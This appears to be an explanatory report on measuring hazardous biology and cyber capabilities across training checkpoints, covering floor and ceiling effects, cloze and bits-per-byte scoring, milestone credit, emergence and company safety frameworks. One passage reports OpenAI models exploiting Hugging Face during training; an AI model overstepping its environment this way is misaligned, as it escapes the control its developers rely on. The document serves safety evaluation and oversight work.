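# Floor and ceiling effects in hazardous-capability tests across a training run

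## Floor and ceiling effects and the stages of a training run

A hazardous-capability test is a set of questions or tasks, called items, meant to show whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, here mainly through biology or cyber attacks. A grader normally marks each item right or wrong. Developers usually test a model that is finished or nearly so, but they can also run the same items on copies saved during training and track how the score changes. If every item is far too hard, the early copies all score near zero, or near what guessing would earn. Educational and psychological testers call this the floor effect. If every item is far too easy, the copies score near the maximum long before training ends, which testers call the ceiling effect. Either effect can hide growth in a dangerous skill from the people monitoring for it.

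### From pretraining to post-training

Training a large language model usually has three stages, though developers draw the lines between them differently. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model a very large body of text and adjusts its weights, the numbers inside the network, to improve its predictions of the next word or word fragment. The result is a base model, which continues text but has had little training to answer questions as an assistant would. Mid-training continues the same prediction training on a smaller, more selective mix of data, often heavy in mathematics, code, scientific writing or long documents. In post-training, the developer first shows the model examples of good responses to instructions and then applies reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the updates strengthen whatever earned a high score from a human rater or an automatic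 checker. Most training to refuse dangerous requests also happens in this stage.

A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. Developers save checkpoints mainly so that they can resume the run after a hardware failure, but testers can also load one and prompt it like any other model.

A model's ability, answer format and willingness to answer change at different times in training. Knowledge of biology or programming builds up through pretraining, and can rise quickly in mid-training if the new data are rich in it. Reinforcement learning then adds skill at long tasks with many steps. OpenAI gave advances in reasoning as a reason for testing more often, because they let it improve models without a major new training run.

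A base checkpoint can also score low because it doesn't answer in the required format. Given a question with four options, it may write a fifth option or another question, and a grader that accepts only a single letter marks it wrong. On a task that requires typing commands into a computer, it may never produce a usable command, so its score of zero is very weak evidence of what it has learned about computer security.

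A model's willingness to answer changes last, and it can lower scores. A model that has learned to refuse may decline an item it could have answered a week earlier. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed standard for reporting biological and chemical tests, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn that readers often cannot tell whether a low score reflects missing ability, weak elicitation or active safeguards. Elicitation is the prompting, tools, repeated attempts and fine-tuning that testers use to bring out what a model can do. Their checklist therefore includes the exact model version and the safeguards in force during the test. One remedy for refusals is to test a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse. Anthropic did so for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute's comparison of eight companies' 2025 safety tests.

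### Floor, ceiling and saturation

A floor effect occurs when scores stay at chance or zero even though the models differ in ability or are improving. A ceiling effect occurs when scores stay near the highest attainable value despite such differences or improvement. That value may be less than 100%, since test sets contain items with wrong or disputed answers. A test is saturated when the strongest models, or the latest checkpoints of a run, score near the ceiling and testers can no longer tell them apart.

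A made-up example shows how much the choice of items matters. Suppose ability rises in equal steps across three checkpoints, from −4 to 0 to +4, and item difficulty is measured on the same scale. The chance of success on an item is 1/(1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)), the simplest formula in item response theory, a family of statistical models for test scores. This chance is 50% when ability equals difficulty. The easy test has 100 items of difficulty −4, the hard test has 100 of difficulty +4, and the mixed test has 50 of each. The table gives the expected number of right answers.

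| Checkpoint | Ability | Easy test | Hard test | Mixed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −4 | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Middle | 0 | 98 | 2 | 50 |
| Late | +4 | 100 | 50 | 75 |

On the easy test, the second half of the growth adds only 2 points, and chance alone moves a score of 98 by more than a point. A developer with only that test would conclude that the model had stopped improving. With only the hard test, the developer would see no progress for half the run and then a sudden leap. Both conclusions would be wrong, because the two gains in ability are equal. The mixed test shows each gain as 25 points, a smaller step than the 48 points given by a test well matched to the model's ability. Guessing would make early progress on the hard test even harder to detect. If its items were multiple-choice with four options, the three scores would be roughly 25, 26 and 63.

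A score at the floor can be used to rule out a capability. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy from an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how. The developer looks for tasks that anyone with the capability could do, and shows that the model robustly cannot do them, even after the kind of effort an attacker with the weights might make. Zeros on every task are the best possible result for this purpose, but they are much less useful for following a training run, because a checkpoint just short of its first success and a checkpoint nowhere near it both score zero. At the ceiling, where a model passes every task, the test can no longer support a claim that the model is safe because it lacks the capability, and it doesn't show how far the model's skill extends beyond the test.

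### The main tests

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) is a set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that would be useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks. The questions stand in for more sensitive knowledge, which the test's makers did not want to publish. Each question has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, tests the ability to troubleshoot laboratory procedures by identifying what has gone wrong and what an experienced virologist would do next. Many items include an image. The test is considerably harder than a knowledge quiz because it covers practical know-how that is hard to find in textbooks.

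Cybench is a collection of security puzzles from "capture the flag" competitions. An AI agent, meaning a model that can use tools and act over many steps, must break into a deliberately vulnerable program or system and recover a hidden string. Under the usual scoring, an agent that completes most of a puzzle but doesn't recover the string gets no credit, so weak models' scores cluster at zero.

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent attempts a multi-step attack, such as breaking in, moving from machine to machine and reaching a target. The Future of Life Institute reports that the ranges Anthropic used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 25 to 50 machines. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on five scenarios of light to medium difficulty. Testers can count the steps an agent completes, so they can measure its progress even when no attack succeeds.

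Some developers already combine tests of different difficulty. According to the same comparison, Google DeepMind tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on undergraduate-level security puzzles, an in-house graduate-level set and a professional-level set. At four of the eight companies, the final rounds of biological and chemical tests used the version that the company then released. Such results describe the end of a training run, so applying them to earlier checkpoints requires further inference.

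### Why developers test before training ends

A model can do harm before anyone outside the company has access to it. Employees use it for their work, and during reinforcement learning it runs code, sometimes with a way to reach other systems. In July 2026 OpenAI models exploited Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) concludes from this that developers should not rely on sandboxing (running a model in a sealed-off environment) alone, and sets out a policy of training frontier models without live internet access. A thief can also steal a checkpoint as easily as a finished model, so METR's template requires the developer to reach the necessary level of security before developing a model that crosses a danger threshold.

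Safeguards also take time to build, as the case of OpenAI's Astra model shows. On 7 August 2026, after a few days of internal tests on the unreleased model, the company announced in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability, the top level on its scale. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in RL training on the company's latest models intended for deployment. The largest planned RL run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads were waiting to move to more secure systems. The company did not conclude that the model met the threshold until 1 September, in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). It used the more than three weeks between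 the first warning and this conclusion to strengthen its controls. If it had waited until release to run the tests, it would have found out when the model was already in wide internal use. The 7 August announcement contained no scores, so it does not show how Astra's skill grew from one checkpoint to the next.

Developers can also use early test scores to make forecasts. Under METR's template, they fit scaling laws, which are curves relating test scores to the computing power used in training, and estimate how much more training it would take for a model to cross a threshold. If the scores are all at the floor or all at the ceiling, the curve is flat and can't support a forecast, so the test needs items that produce scores in between.

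The argument against frequent testing is that rushing makes the tests worse. In the public history of its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) explains why it lengthened the interval between full evaluations from three months to six in October 2024. The round before that change had finished three days late because the teams wanted to refine their elicitation, and some tests had lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step. Weak elicitation lowers scores, so a tight schedule can push checkpoints towards the floor. METR's template addresses this with two tiers of testing. Developers run benchmarks that take little effort throughout development, and begin the more laborious evaluation when a model first crosses a preset score on them.

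### What the EU Code and the company frameworks require

Rules differ on whether a developer must test during a training run, and the EU comes closest to requiring it. The EU's AI Act places duties on providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Providers can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes as voluntary. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), signatories accept that model evaluations are "integral along the entire model lifecycle". The law firm Gilbert + Tobin sets out the sequence: lighter-touch evaluations at "appropriate trigger points" early on, a full risk assessment before the model goes on the market, and monitoring afterwards. Signatories must therefore do some testing before the full assessment, but in a lighter form. Lighter tests will tend to be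 short and automated, and a short test has little room for questions across a wide range of difficulty.

Company frameworks began as voluntary promises, but their wording now has some legal weight. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it, though what counts as a violation is still unclear. They scored twelve frameworks against 65 risk-management criteria and found a median score of 18%. They also found that the frameworks often used phrases such as "may consider" where a firm commitment would matter.

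Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July, has no clause requiring tests during a training run. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It must also produce a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research. Only the public deployment trigger covers biological and chemical weapons, so a jump in an unreleased model's biological skill does not by itself start the 30-day deadline.

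The 2024 version of the policy came closer to testing mid-run. It called for a full assessment after every fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months of accumulated post-training improvements. METR's template has a similar rule. This still gives few readings. If a new model will end with 16 times the effective compute of the last one tested, the compute rule would trigger only two assessments, one a quarter of the way through the run and one at the end. Anthropic has since said it will not use a new frontier model in research on later ones for the first 14 days after training, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

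Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) centres on capability levels at which a model could pose severe risks without further safeguards. On its safety page, the company promises to detect these levels "throughout the model lifecycle", which includes training but specifies no points within it. The company applies safeguards before a model reaches such a level and uses early-warning evaluations to tell when they are needed (Google DeepMind, 2025). These evaluations can give early warning only if they include items that a model can pass before it reaches the level. In 2025, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the alert threshold for help with cyber attacks without reaching the capability level.

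OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) distinguishes "High" capability, which calls for safeguards before deployment, from "Critical" capability, which calls for them during development as well. Applying the rule for Critical models requires testing before the run ends, but the rule sets no timetable for tests. OpenAI has gone further since the Astra episode, and by November 2026 it was evaluating models at the research, internal-deployment and external-deployment stages, with a safety review before each move to the next. This puts a review at the end of training but no fixed series of tests during it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, argued that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier RL run. This would amount to a mid-run requirement, but OpenAI was still writing the framework to codify it.

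Outside assessors have begun to receive checkpoints too. According to the newsletter thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November 2026 that include access to checkpoints from training. The initial assessments concern alignment and safeguards, not biology or cyber skill.

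## Getting a usable score from weak early checkpoints

An early checkpoint usually scores close to the floor of a hazardous-capability test. The tester has to find that floor before trying to elicit better performance from the checkpoint, because a model can score well above 25% on a four-option test without knowing any biology.

### What guessing and shortcuts earn

Suppose a model knows a share p of the answers and guesses the rest. If each guess succeeds with probability c, the expected score is

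score = c + (1 − c)p

With four options, c is 0.25, so a one-point rise in the percentage of items a checkpoint can answer without guessing adds only 0.75 points to its expected score. A rise from 0% to 4% moves the score from 25% to 28%. On a 200-item test, the standard error of a score near 25% (the typical size of its chance variation) is 3.1 points, about as large as the gain. On the 1,273 items in the biology part of WMDP (WMDP-Bio), the standard error is 1.2 points, and the gain is about 2.5 times that. A gain of this size is enough to distinguish the checkpoint from pure guessing. It is weak evidence of progress since an earlier checkpoint, because the earlier score also has error and the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about 1.7 points.

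The formula also assumes that a model without the knowledge picks at random, but such a model can do much better than that on WMDP-Bio. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. With c at 0.25, the formula would convert that score into an estimate that the model knew 28% of the answers. If a checkpoint learned to choose long answers partway through pretraining, its raw score could rise by up to 21 points without any new knowledge of biology.

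O'Brien and colleagues needed a cleaner measure to test whether removing biology text from the training data keeps a model from learning that material. They made two subsets of WMDP-Bio. For the first, which they call robust, they gave three language models the answer options without the question. The models still picked the right option 50 to 55% of the time. The team removed the 405 items that all three got right, which left 868. For the second subset, they scored each answer text separately, without showing the model the list of options (cloze scoring, described below). They removed 197 items that make no sense without the list, such as those with the option "all of the above", and kept 1,076.

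The robust set has a lower floor than the full test, but it is still above 25%. Llama 3.3 70B, the best of the three guessers, got about 696 of the 1,273 items right from the options alone. Subtracting the 405 removed items leaves about 291 right out of 868, or 34%. The same calculation gives 29% and 27% for the other two models. Some of these correct answers may reflect real knowledge, since a model familiar with virology can sometimes spot the one true statement among four. For the same reason, the filter probably removed some items that test knowledge.

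The choice of subset changed what the scores seemed to show. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three 6.9-billion-parameter models, which differ in how much biology text the team removed from their training data.

| Training data | All items | 405 shortcut items | 868 robust items | 1,076 cloze items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8 | 73.3 | 43.2 | 36.3 |
| Weakly filtered | 41.2 | 56.8 | 33.9 | 26.8 |
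| Strongly filtered | 39.9 | 49.1 | 34.7 | 24.4 |

The strongly filtered model scores 40% on the full test and appears to know a fair amount. But it scores 35% on the robust set, about what Llama 3.3 scored without seeing the questions, and 24% on the cloze set, which is chance. These are finished models from separate training runs, not checkpoints of one run, but the filtered ones resemble early checkpoints in having read little of the relevant biology. A tester who gave an early checkpoint only the full test could likewise overestimate what it knows.

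Both checks are cheap. A tester can apply the longest-answer rule to any multiple-choice set in minutes, and can run a few models on the options alone before the training run starts. (Item response theory has a guessing parameter that can give each item a floor of its own.)

### What a zero shows on agent tasks

Guessing almost never recovers a hidden string from a computer system, so the floor on most agent tasks is effectively zero, and even one success is informative. A run of failures is harder to interpret. An agent with a true success rate of r fails 40 independent tasks in a row with probability (1 − r)^40, which is still 5% when r is 7.2%. A score of 0 out of 40 is therefore compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a true success rate as high as about 7%.

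When a model fails every task, dividing 3 by the number of tasks gives a quick approximation of the upper limit on its success rate. By that rule, lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 tasks without a success, far more than most cyber tests contain. The limit applies only to tasks like those in the test. If the 40 tasks are harder than the ones an attacker would face, the model's success rate on the attacker's tasks could be higher than 7%.

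Progress from a score of zero is also hard to show. If an early checkpoint solves none of the 40 tasks, a later one must solve six for the difference to be statistically significant at the 5% level in a standard two-sided test. If it solves five, the probability of so one-sided a result by chance is 6%. A developer who waits for a statistically clear rise may therefore not see one until the agent solves 15% of the tasks.

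### Cloze scoring

Testers usually score a multiple-choice item by showing the model the question with four lettered options and comparing the probabilities it gives to the letters A, B, C and D. An early checkpoint can fail at this simply because it has not yet learned that a letter can stand for an answer. In cloze scoring, the tester gives the model the question without the lettered options, appends the text of each answer in turn, and adds up the log-probabilities of that answer's tokens (words or word fragments). The answer with the highest total counts as the model's choice. This only requires the model to predict text, which pretraining teaches from the start.

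Entrants in E2LM, a competition held at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, had to devise a test of scientific knowledge that gives a clear reading over early checkpoints (Yagoubi, Dahou and colleagues, 2025, *NeurIPS 2025 E2LM Competition*). The organisers, most of them from the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in the United Arab Emirates, trained six models, with a deep and a wide version at each of 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. They gave entrants checkpoints from the first 200 billion tokens of training and kept back those from 200 billion to 1 trillion.

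As a baseline, the organisers compared MMLU, a widely used four-option exam covering 57 subjects, with its cloze version, MMLU-var. On MMLU, the six curves showed no consistent order by size or design until about 180 billion tokens, when one of the two largest models moved ahead of the rest. On MMLU-var, the curves separated by size throughout, and the deep and wide versions of each size also differed. So the small models had some of the knowledge, but the lettered format had hidden it.

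MMLU-var scores reflect more than fluency. Yagoubi and colleagues trained two versions of a small model, one on general web text and the other on a mix rich in science and code. The two scored about the same on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, but the version trained on science and code did clearly better on MMLU-var.

*Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) reports similar evidence from a single long run, using general Portuguese benchmarks to test successive checkpoints of SmolLM3-3B, an open model trained on 11.5 trillion tokens. Five benchmarks, including several in cloze form, showed a reliable trend before 200 billion tokens and became the Easy Set. Lettered multiple-choice tests such as MMLU went into the Hard Set, which needed more than 660 billion. On some benchmarks that required the model to write its own answer, scores took between 755 billion and more than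 a trillion tokens to rise 5% above baseline. A developer who relied on those alone would have had no useful reading for the first several hundred billion tokens.

Cloze scoring needs little compute, only four short passes through the model for each item. It does shrink the test, and O'Brien and colleagues had to drop 197 items, or 15% of the total. The distortions matter more. Adding up log-probabilities penalises long answers because every extra word lowers the total. O'Brien and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by length, but an answer made of common words can still score highest regardless of the question. Cloze scores also run lower than lettered ones. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 72% on all of WMDP-Bio in the usual format and 46% on the cloze set. A developer who switched formats in the middle of a run would see a large drop or jump that had nothing to do with training. The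 simplest protection is to run both formats on every checkpoint from the start and to use the lettered score only once it has risen above its floor.

### The probability of the right answer

Cloze scoring still marks each item right or wrong, which discards how close the model came. A finer measure uses the probability the model gives to the right answer. This is commonly reported as bits per byte, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of that probability, divided by the answer's length in bytes. Lower values are better.

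If a checkpoint gives a 20-byte correct answer (roughly 20 English letters) a probability of 1 in 2^40, it scores 40 bits over 20 bytes, or 2.0 bits per byte. If a later checkpoint gives the same answer a probability of 1 in 2^30, the score falls to 1.5. The answer has become about a thousand times more likely, but accuracy doesn't change if a wrong option still ranks above it.

One can measure whether this makes a better test. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) defines two quantities for any benchmark. Noise is the standard deviation of the score over the last few checkpoints of a run, divided by their mean, so it measures how much the score varies when the model has barely changed. Signal is the gap between the best and worst models in a group trained with similar computing power, divided by the group's mean. A benchmark with a high ratio of signal to noise separates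 models by more than this checkpoint-to-checkpoint variation.

They then replaced the usual score with bits per byte on 30 general benchmarks. They also measured decision accuracy, which is how often the ranking of small models (150 million parameters) trained on different datasets matched the ranking of larger models (1 billion) trained on those same datasets. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Benchmark | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Decision accuracy, usual score | Decision accuracy, bits per byte |
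|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46% | 77% |
| MBPP (short programs) | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68% | 95% |
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89% | 92% |
| Average of all 30 | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77% | 84% |

The largest gains came on tasks that small models could hardly do at all, much as an early checkpoint can hardly do a hard cyber task. But the change made forecasts worse on SQuAD, a reading test, where the error in predicting a 13-billion-parameter model's result from smaller models rose from 8% to 28%. The ratio also does not directly measure what a safety tester wants to see, which is change from one checkpoint of a run to the next, because its signal comes from comparing models trained on different data.

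*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI used this method in one of two test suites for its open Olmo 3 models. The Base Main suite uses ordinary scores and guides the final pretraining run and mid-training. The Base Easy suite is for models of less than about a billion parameters. It takes tasks from the main suite that have a known right answer and scores them in bits per byte, so the questions themselves are no easier. When the team tested both suites on models spanning seven orders of magnitude in training computation, the easy suite registered differences at the bottom of the range, and the main suite was not yet saturated at the top. The second suite is needed because ordinary scores can be close to zero even for finished models. On one set of programming puzzles in the main suite, the finished 7-billion-parameter base model solved 1.4%,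 and several rival models of similar size solved less than 1%.

The results of the E2LM competition are less favourable to probability scores. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026) reports that 128 teams registered but only 12 made a valid submission. Half of each entry's mark was for signal quality, which combined how steadily the score rose with training (Spearman's rank correlation between checkpoint order and score) and how smooth the curve was (its similarity to a copy of itself shifted by a few checkpoints). Another 40% depended on whether the test separated a science-trained model from a web-trained one, and the last 10% on whether the early ranking of the deep and wide models stayed the same later.

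One team, Shaikespear, replaced accuracy with the length-adjusted log-probability of the right answer on MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Its overall score fell from 0.75 to 0.63, signal quality dropped, and the gap between the science-trained and web-trained models narrowed. The team concluded that surface features of the text, such as answer length, can distort a probability measure used alone.

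Two other teams compared the log-probability of the right answer with those of the wrong ones. Morai subtracted the average log-probability of the wrong answers. Noor subtracted only that of the strongest wrong answer, and got a much smoother curve than with accuracy. The comparison removes credit for sounding scientific, because fluency also raises the log-probability of well-phrased wrong answers. *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge*, the abstract of a winning entry, also starts from the concern that models become fluent quickly.

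Both teams also filtered the questions, but a safety tester should not copy this step. Morai kept the half of the questions on which the probability of the right answer rose most during training, and its score rose from 0.72 to 0.80. Noor kept only questions with a rising trend. Selecting questions this way makes a rising curve nearly certain on the models used for the selection. It also discards the questions that no early checkpoint can answer, and in a hazardous-capability test those may be the ones that matter most later in the run.

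Probability scores also need a fixed reference answer, but a laboratory problem or a security puzzle may have many good solutions. These scores suit pretraining better than post-training. A model trained to refuse may give a correct hazardous answer a very low probability even if it knows the answer, and a model trained to reason at length may reach the answer only after pages of working that the score doesn't include.

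A simpler way to cut noise, which works with any of these scores, is to average the scores of neighbouring checkpoints. In the final 30 checkpoints of their 1-billion-parameter runs, Heineman and colleagues saw scores on one science test range over 1.7 points. Averaging raised decision accuracy on the 30-benchmark average from 69% to 71%. A running average also made it easier, at almost every stage of training, to predict which models would finish ahead. The drawback for safety monitoring is that a running average shows a sudden rise several checkpoints late. It therefore makes sense to plot the average for the trend and to set any alarm on the raw scores.

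### Partial credit and repeated attempts

An agent task usually has stages that the tester can count, as on a cyber range, even though it has no answer text whose probability the tester can measure. Milestone credit gives the agent a mark for each stage it completes. Suppose a test has 40 attacks of ten steps each, the agent has the same probability of succeeding at every step, and a single failure ends the attempt.

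| Success rate per step | Chance of finishing an attack | Attacks finished out of 40 | Average steps completed out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 0 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 0.6% | 0 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 2.8% | 1 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 11% | 4 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 35% | 14 | 5.9 |

Skill increases by ten points with each row. The number of finished attacks stays at zero or one for most of the table and then climbs steeply, while the average number of steps changes from the first row on.

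Milestones take work to write, because someone who understands the attack must list its stages and find a way to detect each one. The average number of milestones passed can also mislead, because the opening stages of an attack tend to be routine, such as scanning for open ports. If the average rises from zero to three and stops there, the agent may have learned only the easy part. The tester should therefore report how often agents pass each milestone as well as the average. An agent may also make real progress by a route that the milestones' author did not foresee, and get no credit for it.

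Repeated attempts help when the agent's success is rare but not impossible. If it solves a task in 2% of independent attempts, it has an 18% chance of at least one success in ten attempts and an 87% chance in a hundred. Testers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k. They usually make more than k attempts and estimate pass@k from the number of successes, because this estimate varies less than the result of a single batch of k. Ettinger and colleagues found that raising the number of attempts on coding tasks reduced the noise between mid-training checkpoints.

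The cost rises in proportion to the number of attempts, and for long agent tasks it can be the largest item in the budget. More attempts also do not replace more tasks. If an agent fails all ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, its chance of solving those particular tasks is very low, but it could still solve 7% of a wider set of similar tasks.

Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is meaningless where guessing works. With 20 tries at a four-option question, a random guesser succeeds at least once 99.7% of the time. For cyber tasks, pass@k is realistic when an attacker could try again without being caught and could tell when an attempt had worked. It is less realistic for laboratory advice, because a novice given 100 answers, one of them right, cannot easily tell which one it is. Testers should report the success rate per attempt next to pass@k, so that readers don't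 mistake the effect of extra attempts for greater capability.

### Easier items and brief fine-tuning

The tester can add items that a weak checkpoint has some chance of passing, instead of scoring hard items more finely. For a biology test, these might cover ordinary molecular biology or reading a standard protocol. For a cyber test, they might cover basic command-line use or recognizing a common type of bug. The Olmo 3 team built a similar set for general skills, called BasicSkills. Its six tasks cover skills such as simple arithmetic and coding, and track the first stages of learning in pretraining.

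Such items go stale quickly. The finished 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model scored 89.5% on BasicSkills, and the models it was compared with scored between 80% and 94%, so the set had little room left at the end of the run. Easy questions also tend to have flaws of their own. Yagoubi and colleagues considered SciQ, a set of school-level science questions that gave a good early signal, and found that in 82% of them the prompt contained the answer word for word. Prerequisite items therefore need the same shortcut checks as hard ones. The tester should also keep the two scores separate, because a total that mixes them would rise early on basic biology and look like hazardous skill. (Choosing items automatically to suit each checkpoint is the business of adaptive testing.)

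Another way to address the format problem is brief fine-tuning. Before the test, the developer trains a copy of the checkpoint on harmless questions in the same format, so that it learns how to answer without learning the subject. The tester can also avoid training by putting a few solved examples in the prompt. Corrêa and colleagues used five for every task in their new suite.

To measure how fine-tuning affects scores on a hazardous-knowledge test, O'Brien and colleagues trained two of their finished models on 98,764 multiple-choice documents each from MMLU's training set, after removing any that matched their list of biology terms. The unfiltered model's score on the robust items rose from 43.6% to 45.6%, and the weakly filtered model's rose from 33.9% to 35.8%. The gap between them barely changed, so unfamiliarity with the format did not explain the filtered model's low score. But both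 models had already seen a large collection of instruction examples near the end of pretraining, and a checkpoint from before that stage could gain much more than two points.

The fine-tuning may teach the model the thing under test, or a trick for passing it. In another experiment, the team added documents of deliberately false biology to the training data, expecting WMDP-Bio scores to fall, but they often rose. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that exposure to biology-like text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. A tester can guard against this by using harmless subjects for the fine-tuning, keeping it short, and treating every checkpoint the same way. The fine-tuning adds one small training job per checkpoint. If it also changes the model's general ability, as it did here by lowering MMLU scores by two to three points, the tester has to allow for that too.

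### The dispute over sudden emergence

In 2022 Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent" for abilities that are absent in smaller language models but present in larger ones, and that could not have been predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. If hazardous skills emerge this way, evaluators cannot predict from a series of zeros what the next checkpoint can do.

Schaeffer and colleagues answered in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. If a task requires ten things to go right and the score counts only complete success, steady improvement in each produces a long flat stretch and then a steep rise, as in the table of network attacks above. They argued that most of the reported jumps become gradual slopes under a measure that gives partial credit. Heineman and colleagues' results on mathematics and coding fit this account, since bits per byte improved steadily on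 tasks where the ordinary score was mostly noise.

One reply is that complete success is often what matters. An attack that stops at step nine of ten has not reached its target, so the steep rise in finished attacks is real for the defender, even if success per step rises smoothly. The steep rise is also hard to predict from the smooth curve. In the ten-step example, an agent with a 70% success rate per step finishes 2.8% of its attacks. If the tester can measure the per-step rate only to within five percentage points, the forecast for finished attacks ranges from 1.3% to 5.6%. Real steps also differ in difficulty, and one very hard step can keep the number of finished attacks at zero while the average success rate per step is fairly high.

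Some jumps in performance remain even when the metric is continuous. Du and colleagues reported in 2024 that performance on several benchmarks stayed flat until a model's pretraining loss fell below a certain level and then improved, even under continuous measures. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) describes another case, in public checkpoints of the Pythia language models. When a random sequence appears twice, a model that has learned to copy predicts the second appearance from the first. Howe measured the advantage from copying in nats, a logarithmic unit of probability, so the score was continuous. It was 0.02 at about 1 billion tokens of training and 9.7 at the next public checkpoint, at about 2 billion. Because training had doubled between those two checkpoints, more closely spaced ones might show a slope, though still a steep one.

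The scoring explanation therefore accounts for many jumps but not all. Most of the original argument also concerned models of different sizes rather than checkpoints of one run. Partial credit gives advance notice of a jump that comes from the scoring. But if the model really does acquire a skill over a short stretch of training, only frequent testing will catch it, unless something measurable changes beforehand.

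### Whether an early measure predicts the later skill

A smooth curve is useful as a warning only if it predicts the dangerous skill that appears later. The evidence for such a link is mostly about ordinary skills, and some of it is weaker than it looks. Heineman and colleagues define decision accuracy so that the same measure is used to rank both the small and the large models. High decision accuracy in bits per byte therefore shows that the ranking of small models largely matches the ranking of large ones on that measure. It doesn't show that bits per byte predicts how many problems a larger model will solve.

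The E2LM competition measured ranking consistency within training runs. This is the share of checkpoints between 200 billion and 1 trillion tokens at which the deep and wide versions of a model ranked in the same order as they had on average between 100 and 200 billion tokens. TII reports that ranking consistency was 0.84 when the Shaikespear team scored MMLU in cloze form, and 0.73 on MMLU Pro. Chance would give about 0.5. Early cloze scores therefore helped predict later ones, but again only on the same test.

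General ability is a poor proxy for hazardous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one scored almost the same on MMLU (44.9% and 44.8%), but they scored 36% and 27% on the cloze version of WMDP-Bio, with the second score close to chance. A developer who used MMLU to estimate dangerous biology knowledge early in training could not have told these two models apart. The researchers created this gap on purpose by removing biology text, but a run that adds specialised data in mid-training could produce a model with more hazardous knowledge than its MMLU score suggests.

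Howe tried to forecast when a copying skill would appear, using 30 very small models trained on an artificial language and identical except for their random starting point. Howe tracked an internal component that attends to the previous token, a known building block of copying. The time at which this component formed predicted when copying would appear, with a rank correlation of 0.98 and a typical warning of 975 training steps, about 15% of the run. Training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the change as it happened. The models' early partial success at copying, the closest measure here to milestone credit, did not predict the timing (correlation of −0.03).

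Howe then built a language in which the internal component is useful for another purpose, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The component formed in all ten, so the simple rule gave ten false alarms. A rule that required both the component and some partial success gave none. This favors using two different kinds of early sign over one, but copying in a two-layer model is very different from troubleshooting a virology experiment. The method also requires a known internal component, and researchers have not identified one for complex laboratory or cyber skills.

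To check a proxy for such skills, a developer would have to measure the proxy on early checkpoints from several runs and compare it with each run's final hazardous-capability scores. One run isn't enough, since almost any two quantities that rise during training will correlate within it. The runs must also differ in when or whether the skill appears. Howe could not test the forecasts on the public Pythia models because the copying skill appeared at the same point in training in all five versions examined.

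## Estimating item difficulty from model answers

A percentage score depends on both the model's ability and how hard the items are. Item response theory (IRT) separates the two by estimating both from a table of right and wrong answers.

### The table of answers

The tester gives the same items to a group of models, called the calibration sample, and records 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A very small table might look like this.

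| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Model D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The row totals are a first guess at ability, and the column totals are a first guess at difficulty. Both guesses are unreliable when different models take different items. An item that 80% of strong models pass can be harder than one that 50% of weak models pass. Models with the same total can also pass different items. Models C and D have the same total, but C passes item 4 and D fails it. IRT therefore treats each answer as random, with a probability that depends on the model and the item.

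### The three formulas

The one-parameter formula, also known as the Rasch model, is the one behind the made-up example at the start:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

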